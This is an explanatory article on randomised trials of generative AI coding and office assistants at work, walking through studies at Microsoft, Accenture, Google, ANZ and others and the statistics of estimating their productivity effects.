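# Randomised trials of generative AI tools at work: what the field studies found and why they are hard to run

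## What a workplace trial measures

A randomised controlled trial uses chance to decide who gets something and who goes without. Since 2022 a handful of research teams have run such trials on generative AI tools, which write text or computer code on request, in companies whose staff went on with their normal jobs. The employers want to know what they get for their money. A large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on one kind of tool, according to the Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They also found that some earlier field experiments with programmers showed no significant change in output, while one showed a significant rise.

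Most of the trials concern tools for programmers. A coding assistant suggests code as the developer types, or answers questions about it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes the GitHub Copilot of 2022 and 2023 as an assistant of this sort, an autocomplete whose suggestions the developer accepted or ignored. A coding agent takes an instruction and carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands as it goes. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI are agents that developers start from the command line, and one developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". Because developers work differently with an agent, there is no good reason to expect an autocomplete's effect to carry over to it. The name "Copilot" covers assistants,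 agents and a separate product for office workers, so a result means little without the product and the date.

### Users and non-users

A company that has bought licences already has telemetry, the software's automatic records of who did what and when. An analyst can use these records to compare how much users and non-users of the tool produce, but the difference is not necessarily the effect of the tool.

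In September 2023, a hundred developers at NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public body, volunteered for GitHub Copilot licences. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) compares the code that 25 users and 14 non-users added in the year before and the year after. In the year before, the future users added 188 lines a week and the non-users 80. In the year after, the users added about 200 and the non-users about 70. So 108 lines of the 130-line gap existed before anybody had the tool, because the developers who chose Copilot were already adding more code. The study found no statistically significant change in the users' activity after they adopted it, though 39 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

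Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale at Microsoft in early 2026. Engineers who had been creating two or more packaged code changes a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers who had created none. The odds were 216% higher for engineers when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager were using it than when none were. Users therefore cluster in particular parts of the company and on particular projects, which may do well or badly in a given quarter for reasons unrelated to the tool.

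One fix is to compare each person's work in weeks when they used the tool a lot with their work in weeks when they did not. This accounts for lasting differences between people, but a harder problem remains. As Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) explain in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, a crunch week before a deadline could raise both a developer's use of Copilot and the amount of code they finish, even if Copilot did nothing. Heilman and colleagues adjust for hours spent coding, but they must still assume that no unmeasured cause drives both, and no one can test that assumption directly.

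Random assignment spreads keen and reluctant people roughly equally between the group that gets the tool and the group that doesn't. It does the same for every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Before Microsoft assigned Copilot at random in September 2022, the control group (those who would work without it) was completing 0.86 code changes a week and the treatment group (those who would have it) 0.87. At NAV IT, by contrast, the figures for the two groups were 80 and 188.

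Chance can still leave a gap between the groups, especially in a small trial. Among 320 developers at the consulting firm Accenture, Cui and colleagues found that before the trial, the treatment group had been saving 3.64 small changes a week and the control group 2.56. They adjusted for this by comparing each developer with that developer's own earlier record. Unlike the gap from self-selection at NAV IT, chance gaps of this kind shrink as the groups grow.

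### Set tasks and ordinary work

After randomly assigning people to groups, researchers still have to decide what those people will do. In a set-task trial, also called a lab trial, they choose a task that usually takes one session, encourage the treatment group to use the tool, and time the work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a small web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Everyone does the same task, so the times are easy to compare, and the trial produces results quickly.

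By mid-2024, Microsoft researchers who had run many such trials wanted to do a different kind of study. *Generative AI in Real-World Workplaces* (Jaffe, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which collects more than a dozen of the company's studies, points out that most earlier research used tasks that researchers had designed and had largely picked because they expected AI to do them well. Those tasks mostly required general knowledge. Models do best on generic tasks because they learn mainly from public data, but a real job often depends on knowledge specific to the firm.

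In a small experiment in the same report, two Microsoft researchers gave 23 Java developers one of two tasks, with or without Copilot. Copilot cut the time by 36% on new code with familiar components, but made no substantial difference on changes to existing code with unfamiliar components. Each combination had only about six people, so neither result deserves much weight alone. Still, a team that ran only one of the tasks would have reached a very different conclusion about Copilot depending on which one it chose.

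A tool can greatly speed up a coding task but raise a developer's output over a month only modestly, because coding is a small part of the job. Jaffe and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers spend only 21% of their time writing code. If a tool halved that time, it would free about a tenth of the working week. Total output would rise by about 12% if the developer spent the freed time on the usual mix of coding, meetings and review.

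A workplace trial, also called a field experiment, measures how a tool affects people's ordinary work over a period such as a month. People choose their own tasks, use the tool or ignore it, and pass work to colleagues who may be in the other group. This can produce spillover, where one person's tool affects another person's work. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* that workers outside the lab also have to find out for themselves which parts of their job the tool helps with, and change their habits gradually. The result therefore depends on how much the tool speeds up suitable tasks, how often those tasks come up, whether people remember to use it and what they do with the time they save. This makes it harder to interpret than the time taken on a single task, but closer to what a company gets when it buys licences.

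The 2024 report was optimistic that the gains found in the lab were beginning to appear in ordinary work, though it acknowledged that Microsoft had paid for all the research and had a commercial interest in the results. It was also open about the limits of its measurements. In its largest trial, with office workers in more than 60 organisations, researchers logged emails, meetings and documents without looking at the contents, so they could tell that people edited more documents but not whether the documents were any good. Asking workers does not solve the problem, because they tended to report larger time savings than researchers measured.

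Output is easier to measure in programming because developers' work is recorded as they do it. A developer saves small changes as "commits", then bundles them into a pull request, which colleagues review and, if they approve, merge into the main product. Many of the trials count pull requests as units of output. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within one organisation, though it differs a good deal between organisations. Before the trials, developers at Microsoft completed about 0.86 pull requests a week and those at Accenture 0.13, but this doesn't show that Microsoft's developers worked six times as hard. For this reason, the trials usually report results as percentages.

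Counting merged pull requests favours small, frequent ones, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues concede, and does not measure the value they deliver. If a tool leads developers to split the same work into smaller pull requests, the count rises even though the amount of work does not. Random assignment does not correct for this, because the tool does cause the extra pull requests.

### Access and use

Some people given access to a tool in a workplace trial never use it. Take-up is the share of people with access who use the tool, and it depends heavily on what counts as use. Dillon and colleagues reported both a broad and a narrower measure from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot for office workers, between September 2023 and October 2024. Over 90% of the workers with access tried it at least once in six months, and the average worker with access used it in 41% of the weeks.

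The opposite problem is contamination, which occurs when people in the control group use the tool or a similar one. It happens even in set-task trials. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84% of the treatment group used an optional AI assistant, and the researchers estimated that 13% of the control group also used AI. They identified likely users in the control group by looking for people who left the experiment's page and whose answers then suddenly grew longer, as the answers of assistant users did.

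Contamination is harder to see at work, and probably more common, because workers can easily open a chatbot in their browser. Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in early 2024, and 78% of those who used AI were using at least some tools that their employer had not provided. In *Dear Diary* (2024), a trial of GitHub Copilot at a large software company, researchers told the control group not to use generative AI coding tools for three weeks. But in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, some control workers obtained licences anyway, and both groups may have been using ChatGPT.

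A workplace trial can estimate two effects. The effect of access, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between the randomly assigned groups, regardless of who used the tool. People who ignored the tool stay in the treatment group, because dropping them would let self-selection back in. The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, is the effect on people who use the tool because they were assigned to it.

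An invented example shows how they are related. A company puts 100 developers in each group. Everyone merges 10 pull requests a month without the tool and 12 with it, so use raises output by 20%. In the treatment group 60 people use it, and the group merges 60 × 12 + 40 × 10 = 1,120. In the control group 10 people get hold of it, and the group merges 10 × 12 + 90 × 10 = 1,020. The difference is 100 pull requests, or one per developer, which is 10% of the usual ten. That is the effect of access. Assignment changed the behaviour of only half the developers (60% minus 10%), and the whole difference comes from that half, so the effect on each of them must be twice as large:

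$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{use in treatment group} - \text{use in control group}} = \frac{10\%}{0.60 - 0.10} = 20\%$$

Dividing the difference in output by the difference in the number of users works even when users and non-users differ. Suppose that, without the tool, the 60 keenest developers in each group would merge 12 pull requests a month and the other 40 would merge 7. Only keen developers use the tool, and it adds two pull requests a month for each user. In the treatment group, all 60 use it and merge 14 each, while non-users merge 7, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the tool doubles output. If 10 developers in the control group also use it, the group totals are still 1,120 and 1,020. Dividing the difference of 100 by the 50 extra users in the treatment group gives the correct effect of two pull requests per user.

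Imbens and Angrist (1994) gave this quantity its technical name and showed when researchers can estimate it. It is an average for the people whose behaviour the assignment changes, here 50 in every 100. It leaves out the 40 who ignore the tool and the 10 who would use it regardless. Cui and colleagues suggest that it would overstate the average for everybody if the developers with most to gain were the ones who responded to the invitation, and understate it if the responders wrote little code.

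The division assumes that assignment affects output only through use of the tool. At Accenture, the treatment group was offered a training session and managers encouraged people to use Copilot. Either might break the assumption by changing how hard someone works. In the invented example, if a pep talk raised the treatment group's output by one percentage point, the division would add two points to the tool's estimated effect. It also doubles the margin of error.

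The definition of use matters here as well. Dillon and colleagues report that access to Microsoft 365 Copilot cut time on email by 1.3 hours a week, and that regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks, cut it by 3.6 hours. A worker who opened Copilot in a third of the weeks counts as a non-user, but any time that worker saved is part of the 1.3 hours, and the division that produces the 3.6 hours assigns it to regular users. The 3.6 hours is therefore probably somewhat high. The researchers note that if any use counted, the effect of use would be close to the effect of access.

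A manager who offers licences and leaves people alone should expect something like the effect of access, while one who expects nearly everyone to take up the tool may do better with the effect of use. Contamination lowers the measured effect of access. The invented company would have seen a difference of 12% instead of 10% if nobody in its control group had used AI. Dividing by the gap in use between the groups corrects for this, as long as the researchers know who used what and the gap is reasonably large. When nearly everyone in both groups uses AI, the gap approaches zero and the estimate becomes worthless. Heilman and colleagues judged that a trial of Copilot was no longer feasible at Microsoft, because engineers who had the established tool taken away would switch to an alternative, and the trial would measure the effect of losing it rather than the benefit of having it.

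## Trials with a task set by the researchers

Peng and colleagues ran their trial between 15 May and 20 June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. Other researchers have since compared their own results with its headline figure of 55.8%.

The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and picked 45 at random to use Copilot. The task was to write a simplified web server that read the text of a request and returned the text of the right reply, with no real network traffic. Everyone started from the same skeleton code and could see, but not change, twelve automatic tests. The researchers timed each freelancer from when they copied the files until they submitted code that passed all twelve tests. The control group could search the web as usual. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and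 a half hours, which gave everyone a reason to work quickly.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group 161. "55.8% faster" means 55.8% less time, so a developer with Copilot could write about 2.3 of these servers in the time it took to write one without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of savings compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial is strong evidence that Copilot helped but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

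Only 35 people in each group completed both the task and the survey, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. Random assignment balances the full groups but not the finishers. If Copilot helped some weaker developers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would raise its group's average time, and the study would understate the benefit. If it frustrated some slow developers into quitting, the study would overstate it. Four people in the control group took more than 300 minutes, but the result holds without them. Participants estimated, on average, that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, which was less than the measured gain. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

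Most of the freelancers came from India and Pakistan, and half the group earned less than $20,000 a year. ANZ, an Australian bank with about 5,000 engineers, wanted to know how Copilot would affect its own staff. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that ran from mid-June to the end of July 2023. After the volunteers had tried the tool for two weeks, the researchers split them at random into two halves. One half solved six short Python exercises with Copilot, and the other half solved the same six without it. The next week the halves swapped, so that those who had worked without Copilot now used it, and everyone solved six new exercises. Swapping lets researchers compare each engineer with themselves, which is useful because programmers differ so much in speed.

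The engineers reported an average of 31 minutes per exercise without Copilot and 18 with it, a saving of 42%. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because nobody timed them and, as volunteers, they probably liked the tool already. A hundred people doing twelve exercises would have produced 1,200 answers, but the researchers received 200 and kept 172 after removing duplicates and unsolved exercises. Their test of whether the saving could be due to chance used a sample of only 22. When people choose which exercises to attempt and report, the swap no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

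Chatterjee and colleagues chose short algorithmic puzzles over realistic workplace tasks so that staff could fit them around their normal jobs. They also wanted to compare the security of the code, but such short programs left little room for mistakes, and the security scan found almost no problems in either group's code. They suggested a longer, project-style task for any repeat. The bank still went ahead with Copilot, and about 1,000 engineers were soon using it. The trial had found a 42% saving on the puzzles, but according to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*, Tim Hogarth, the bank's technology chief and a co-author of the study, later said that the benefits varied between teams and that the bank had not settled on a way to measure their collective value.

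### A task from inside Google

In June and July 2024, Google's researchers tried harder to make their task realistic. They began with Peng's web server task and looked for a similar one that their engineers might do in a normal week and that would use the full range of the company's tools (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

The researchers changed both the participants and the setting. The 96 participants were full-time Google engineers who had been there for at least a year and were proficient in C++. The engineers worked in their usual editor and in the company's own code repository.

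The researchers then changed the task so that each engineer started with an unfamiliar change of ten files and 474 lines instead of a nearly empty file. The engineers had to turn this code into a service that records messages from a product in Google's storage system. This meant working out what the existing code did, looking up the company's standards, writing new code, and updating the build and test files to match. The researchers measured time in the editor and in related tools such as code search and debuggers, so the total included reading and looking things up.

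The researchers trained everyone on the AI features before randomly assigning them to groups, so that training could not explain a difference between the groups. The treatment group then switched on three features, all of them coding assistants rather than agents. One completed code as the engineer typed, one adjusted pasted code to fit the surrounding code, and one wrote or edited code from plain-English instructions.

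Much of the trial was still artificial. The product was fake, and the instructions specified what to build, whereas real work often has no obvious solution. The researchers booked time in people's calendars and kept the task to under three hours. It ended when the tests passed, before the colleague review that a real change requires. The engineers also couldn't choose whether to use AI. Everyone at Google already had access to these features, so some of the control group had to switch off tools they were used to, and part of the gap could reflect that disruption.

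The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the control group 114, a saving of 16%. Paradis and colleagues compared the times proportionally, which gives less weight to a few very slow sessions, and found a statistically significant gap, with a p-value of 0.038. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference. After they adjusted for differences between the engineers, their best estimate was a saving of 21%, with a confidence interval from about 40% less time to 3% more, but the p-value rose to 0.086, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

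The adjustment mattered because random assignment happened to put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group, 44% of engineers normally coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% in the control group, and these engineers took about a third less time whichever group they were in. Without the adjustment, the estimated time saving was 26%, and roughly five points of that came from having more fast engineers in the AI group. Gaps like this are common with only 48 people on each side.

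Google's trial found an effect of 21%, compared with 56% in the trial by Peng and colleagues. Paradis and colleagues think the main reason is the participants, since freelancers vary more in skill than Google's engineers. That is plausible, but the tools and the task also differed. The task could explain the gap just as well, since Copilot helped mainly with new code in the small Microsoft experiment with Java developers. Comparing the two trials can't separate these causes. Chance may also account for a good part of the gap, because the confidence intervals overlap between 21% and 40%.

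These trials also leave it unclear who gains most. Peng and colleagues found hints of larger savings for less experienced developers. At ANZ, beginners in Python reported saving 52% and advanced users 40%, but the beginners' figure is based on 26 answers. At Google, senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more, but the data were also consistent with no difference.

### From one task to a month of work

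Random assignment supports the claim that Copilot made the freelancers in its trial faster at the toy server task, and that Google's tools probably made its engineers faster at the logging service task. Neither trial shows how often such tasks come up at work or whether people would use the tools unprompted, because the researchers set the tasks and the tool use in advance.

Suppose a tool reduces the time spent on tasks like Google's by 21%, such tasks fill 10 hours of a 40-hour week, and engineers remember to use the tool for half of them. They would save about one hour a week, or 2.6% of their time. If they also used it on tasks where it slowed them down, they might save nothing.

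Paradis and colleagues note that their 21% time saving is in line with the 26% rise in completed pull requests that Cui and colleagues estimated for GitHub Copilot in three companies. The two figures are even closer than they look, because taking 21% less time means doing 27% more per hour. But little can be concluded from the match, since coding is only a small part of a developer's week. The effect may even reverse outside a set task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects.

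### Code that someone else has to change

Timing a task also leaves out what happens afterwards. Developers spend years changing code that other people wrote, and a tool that saves an hour today could add two hours to the next person's work. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025.

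In the first phase of the experiment, participants added a search filter to a small recipe website, whose code the researchers had deliberately made messy, and submitted 76 solutions. About half of these came from people using AI assistants of their choice, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot. In the second phase, 75 other people each received one of the solutions at random and added another filter to it without AI. If AI produced code that was hard to work with, the people who received it should have been slower.

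They were not noticeably slower. The median time was 136 minutes for people who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. That looks like a sizeable saving, but the p-value was 0.56, so a gap this large would arise by luck more often than not. The researchers also scored the final code with CodeHealth, a commercial measure that runs from 1 to 10 and marks code down for features that make it hard to understand. The averages were 8.49 and 8.44, again with no significant difference. (Borg works for the company that sells the measure.)

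Borg and colleagues reasonably conclude that they saw no warning signs of code that is harder to maintain, but the experiment could easily have missed a problem. They had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they got 75. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many had to estimate their time afterwards. In a further analysis, the effect of inheriting code from a habitual AI user ranged from 45% less time to 32% more, and a company would certainly notice a 32% increase on every later change.

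Borg and colleagues randomised who inherited which code, but not who used AI to write it. To discourage cheating, they let only people who already preferred AI use it in the first phase, and drew the other group from those who did not meet that test. The two sets of code therefore differ in the kind of person who wrote them as well as in whether AI was used. The AI group, for instance, contained more Java beginners. The researchers adjusted for Java skill, but they could not adjust for every difference. For the same reason, their finding that the AI group finished the first phase in 30.7% less time at the median is not a randomised result.

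In the first phase, four of the AI-assisted solutions each added more than 2,000 lines, about as much code as the entire original program, and one of them added 10,788. Nobody working without AI added more than 660. Most AI users added far less than those four, and their median was lower than that of the participants without AI. The very large additions still deserve a larger trial, because someone has to maintain the extra code even if each file scores well.

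### What the developers learned

Measuring speed also leaves out how AI affects the developer. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial at Anthropic in which 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

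The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points, p = 0.01). The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference. But four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

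The time AI saved seems to have depended on whether the instructions included hints about Python syntax. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, but the researchers saw in screen recordings that the control group was struggling with ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. They added syntax hints for the main trial, and most of the time advantage disappeared. The samples are too small to be sure that the hints were responsible.

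Contamination was also a serious problem in the pilots. In the first, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens, though an employer could hardly record its staff's screens for months.

Within the AI group, people who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups had four and seven members, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap is weak evidence that asking questions protects learning. The better learners may simply have been more curious. Anthropic makes the same caveat in its own account of the trial. It also describes the participants as mostly junior, though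 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

The quiz came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month, or whether developers would have closed it the next time they used Trio. A later experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), also found that people who asked for AI help did worse once the help was removed, though here too participants chose whether to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage logs cover huge numbers of workers but don't measure what they have learned, which controlled studies can do only on a small scale.

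## GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer that has stayed anonymous gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers and made the others wait, while everyone continued their normal work. Cui and colleagues combined the results from 4,867 developers and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, which is very wide for a study of this size.

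Much of the imprecision arose because the companies ran the trials to decide whether, or how widely, to adopt Copilot, and shared the data with the researchers. The number of developers and how long some of them waited for access depended on what each business would accept. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, collaborated on all three trials, and two of the six researchers worked there. All three trials tested the autocomplete version of Copilot available at the time, not a later agent.

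### How each company ran its trial

Microsoft's trial was the first to start. In the first week of September 2022, the company randomly assigned 50.4% of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States, to the treatment group. It assigned 616 people individually and the other 1,130 by team, with about six people per team. The treatment group received an email inviting them to sign up for Copilot and describing it as a way to be more productive. The control group received nothing.

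When the trial began, ChatGPT was still three months from release, and most developers knew little about tools of this kind. After two weeks, only 8.5% of the treatment group had signed up for Copilot. Microsoft sent two reminders in the second half of February 2023, and within two weeks take-up had risen to 42.5%. By then the control group had also heard about AI coding tools, and some of its members were asking for Copilot. Microsoft gave the group access in April, earlier than planned. The trial had lasted nearly eight months, but the two groups' use of Copilot differed substantially only in about the last two.

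Accenture's trial ran from late July to December 2023 with 320 developers at offices in Southeast Asia. The company assigned people individually and put 61.3% of them in the treatment group. It promoted Copilot much more heavily than Microsoft had, through voluntary online training and encouragement from managers. Take-up passed 60% within a month or two and then levelled off. The control group waited the full five months for access. This was probably the cleanest of the three trials, but also by far the smallest.

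The third company had 3,054 developers and was unwilling to withhold Copilot from any of them for long, so it randomised when they got access. According to Cui and colleagues' entry in a public trial register, the company divided 432 teams into six roughly equal groups and gave access to one group a week during September and October 2023. It did nothing else to encourage use. The first teams got Copilot about six weeks before the last, and after that there was no control group.

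Only ten people in the control group at Microsoft and one at Accenture used Copilot early. But the researchers tracked only Copilot. ChatGPT was publicly available for most of the Microsoft trial and all of the other two, and anyone in the treatment or control groups could have asked it for code. The trials therefore measure what Copilot added to whatever other AI tools developers were using. Developers probably used almost none in September 2022 and rather more a year later.

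The total of 4,867 excludes some people the companies randomised. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues removed 208 people who turned out not to be software developers and 16 who had changed organisation within the company. At the third company, they removed 24 people who got Copilot before their date. The group there was 3,054, so their removal is unlikely to bias the result much. That left 1,521 developers at Microsoft, 316 at Accenture and 3,030 at the third company.

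### From assignment to the effect of use

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, being in the treatment group raised pull requests by 3.91%. Most of that group had not used Copilot, so this effect of access is much smaller than the effect of use, which Cui and colleagues estimate at 22.19% for the same weeks. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the share of developers who had adopted Copilot was, on average, only about 18 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Cui and colleagues count developers as having adopted Copilot from the first time they try it, even if they stop using it the next day.

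Dividing by 0.18 also multiplies the noise by more than five. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side. At Microsoft, the standard error was 3.83 points for the effect of access and 22.02 points for the effect of use, so the 22% estimate for the effect of use was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

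The pull request data were noisy. Developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, and those at Accenture completed none in 87%. One person at Microsoft recorded 892 in a single week, presumably using some automated process.

Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to weeks in which adoption differed more between the groups. If the treatment group completed 2% more pull requests by chance in a week in September 2022, when the gap in adoption was 8 percentage points, the estimated effect of use would be off by 2 / 0.08 = 25 percentage points. The same chance difference in a week in mid-March 2023, when the gap was about 42 points, would produce an error of less than 5 points.

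The researchers first remove each developer's usual level of output and any ups and downs that everyone shares, such as holidays. What remains is, in simplified form, this calculation:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\sum_t g_t \, d_t}{\sum_t g_t^2}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gap in adoption between the groups in week $t$, and $d_t$ is the gap in output. Each week alone gives the estimate $d_t / g_t$. The formula averages these estimates with weights proportional to $g_t^2$, so the March week counts about 28 times as much as the September one. If Copilot's effect and the amount of noise are the same every week, these weights give the most precise estimate. Without the extra weighting, the estimate would be $\sum d_t / \sum g_t$, and the March week would count only about five times as much.

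The weighting also let Cui and colleagues use data from the end of the trial. Once Microsoft opened Copilot to everyone, the control group began to catch up, but by January 2024 its adoption had reached only 64.0%, against 75.6% in the treatment group. The remaining gap resulted from the original random assignment, so those months still provided some information. Counting them as heavily as March 2023 would have made the estimate much noisier, so the weights gave them little influence.

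Because of the weighting, the Microsoft result mostly describes a few weeks in the spring of 2023. If Copilot worked better or worse at other times, the weighted average would miss it. Weighting raises the Microsoft estimate from 10.53% to 27.38% and lowers its standard error from 24.82 to 12.88. For all three companies together, Cui and colleagues get 26.08% with the weights and 18.73% without. The unweighted confidence interval runs from about −11% to 48%, so the headline result is statistically significant only with the weighting.

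### Combining three noisy answers

The table shows what each company contributed. The last column gives a second set of estimates that Cui and colleagues calculated without relying on the random assignment.

| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of use on pull requests (standard error) | Weight in the pooled effect | Difference-in-differences (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.38% (12.88) | 64% | 7.63% (2.49) |
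| Accenture | 316 | 17.94% (18.72) | 30% | 52.65% (9.46) |
| Third company | 3,030 | 54.03% (42.63) | 6% | 1.70% (2.47) |
| All three | 4,867 | 26.08% (10.3) | 100% | 6.24% (1.72) |

To combine the companies, the researchers weighted each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. For Microsoft that is 1/12.88² = 0.00603, for Accenture 1/18.72² = 0.00285, and for the third company 1/42.63² = 0.00055. The total is 0.00943, and dividing each figure by it gives the weights of 64%, 30% and 6%. The pooled estimate is then

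$$0.64 \times 27.38 + 0.30 \times 17.94 + 0.06 \times 54.03 \approx 26.1$$

or 26.08 before rounding the weights. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{0.00943} = 10.3$, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give the interval from about 6% to 46%.

The study had less statistical power than one would expect from a sample of 4,867 developers. The third company employed 62% of them but received only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because its developers' access dates differed by only a few weeks and the comparison provided almost no information. Accenture's 316 developers received five times as much weight as the third company's. Only Microsoft's estimate is statistically significant by itself, with a confidence interval from 2% to 53%.

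Cui and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of their *Management Science* paper that "results vary across experiments". The estimated effects range from 18% to 54%, but chance would produce a spread at least this big about three times in four if Copilot had exactly the same effect in all three companies. The data are just as compatible with real differences. Accenture's developers work for many clients and may use less common programming languages, on which Copilot is weaker. Some of them may also have adopted it mainly to please their managers, while at Microsoft the people who answered an email may have been those who expected to benefit. Three companies are too few to tell which of these explanations matters.

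Cui and colleagues pooled data from Microsoft and Accenture for the months before the control groups got access, and estimated that access raised pull requests by 4.66%, with a standard error of 3.56. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2% to 12%, so it includes zero. The researchers warn against using this estimate as a forecast, since developers took up coding assistants much more readily in later years than in 2022. Their point about take-up is fair, but it depends on later users gaining as much as the early ones did.

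### The trial that Accenture abandoned

Accenture had begun an earlier trial in April 2023, also in Southeast Asia. That same month it announced 19,000 layoffs, which removed 42% of the participants, and it abandoned the trial. The layoffs affected the treatment and control groups about equally, so Cui and colleagues could still compare the 204 developers who kept their jobs. But Microsoft had stopped logging all of the usage data, and nobody knows who in the control group used Copilot before October 2023.

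The researchers assumed that nobody in the control group used Copilot. On that assumption, they estimated that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39.18%, with a standard error of 36.78. They call the assumption conservative because up to 10% of the control group may already have been using Copilot. Counting those people as non-users overstates the gap in adoption between the two groups, and dividing by a larger gap moves the estimate towards zero. Since the estimate was negative, complete records would probably have put it somewhat further below zero, with a larger standard error.

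The 39% fall in pull requests is weak evidence about Copilot's effect. These developers had been completing 0.08 pull requests a week, or about one every three months, so the fall amounts to one fewer per person every seven or eight months. Commits and builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) both rose, though neither rise was statistically significant. The developers were also working in unusual conditions, because two in five participants had just lost their jobs.

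Adding the abandoned trial lowers the pooled estimate from 26.08% to 21.34%, with a standard error of 9.92 and an interval from about 2% to 41%. There were good reasons to leave the trial out, and Cui and colleagues report it openly, but 21% is probably the better figure for anyone who wants a single estimate from all the randomised evidence. The difference is less than half a standard error, so it matters little except that the lower estimate is less clearly above zero.

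Decisions like this are why researchers register a trial before it starts, fixing the outcome and the method of analysis in advance. Cui and colleagues registered theirs on 7 October 2024, long after all the trials had finished. InfoQ (2024) had reported the 26.08% figure the month before. Cui and colleagues call the trial "post-registered" and explain that the companies had run the experiments and that they themselves only analysed the data.

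Late registration doesn't make the result wrong, but readers have to take more on trust because nobody can now know which main outcome or method the researchers would have chosen before seeing any data. The registry entry lists pull requests, commits, builds and the build success rate as primary outcomes, whereas the paper treats pull requests as the main one. The pooled effect on commits is 13.55% (standard error 10.0), which is not significant, and the effect on builds is 38.38% (standard error 12.55), which is. The weighting is a sensible method that economists had used before. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an early preview with 1,974 developers at Microsoft and Accenture, already used it, and its results also reached significance only with the weights.

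### The estimates that ignore random assignment

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in developers' output after they start using Copilot with the change over the same weeks among developers who have not started. Because it includes everyone who adopts Copilot, whenever and for whatever reason, it is far more precise than the experimental estimate. Across the three companies, the estimated increase in output is 6.24% (standard error 1.72), about a quarter of the experimental estimate.

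The method works only if the output of users and non-users would have changed in parallel without Copilot. People may well start using a coding tool at the beginning of a project, when they have little finished work to submit, which would make Copilot look worse than it is. They may also start during a burst of coding, when they have a lot to submit, which would make it look better. The estimate is lower than the experimental one at Microsoft and the third company but much higher at Accenture, so no single bias explains all three. Accenture's 52.65% also depends on the statistical model, and it fell to 22.54% when Cui and colleagues used one designed for counts.

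Both estimates may be right, because they cover different developers. The experimental figure is an average for developers who adopted Copilot because of their assignment, while the other covers everyone who adopted it. Cui and colleagues suggest that the first group gained more than average at Microsoft and less than average at Accenture. A simpler explanation is that the difference could be due to chance. The 6.24% estimate lies just inside the experimental interval, so the trials cannot rule out an effect that small. They give decent evidence that this version of Copilot helped, but the 26% gain is the middle of a very wide range and would have been an unreliable figure for a company to budget on.

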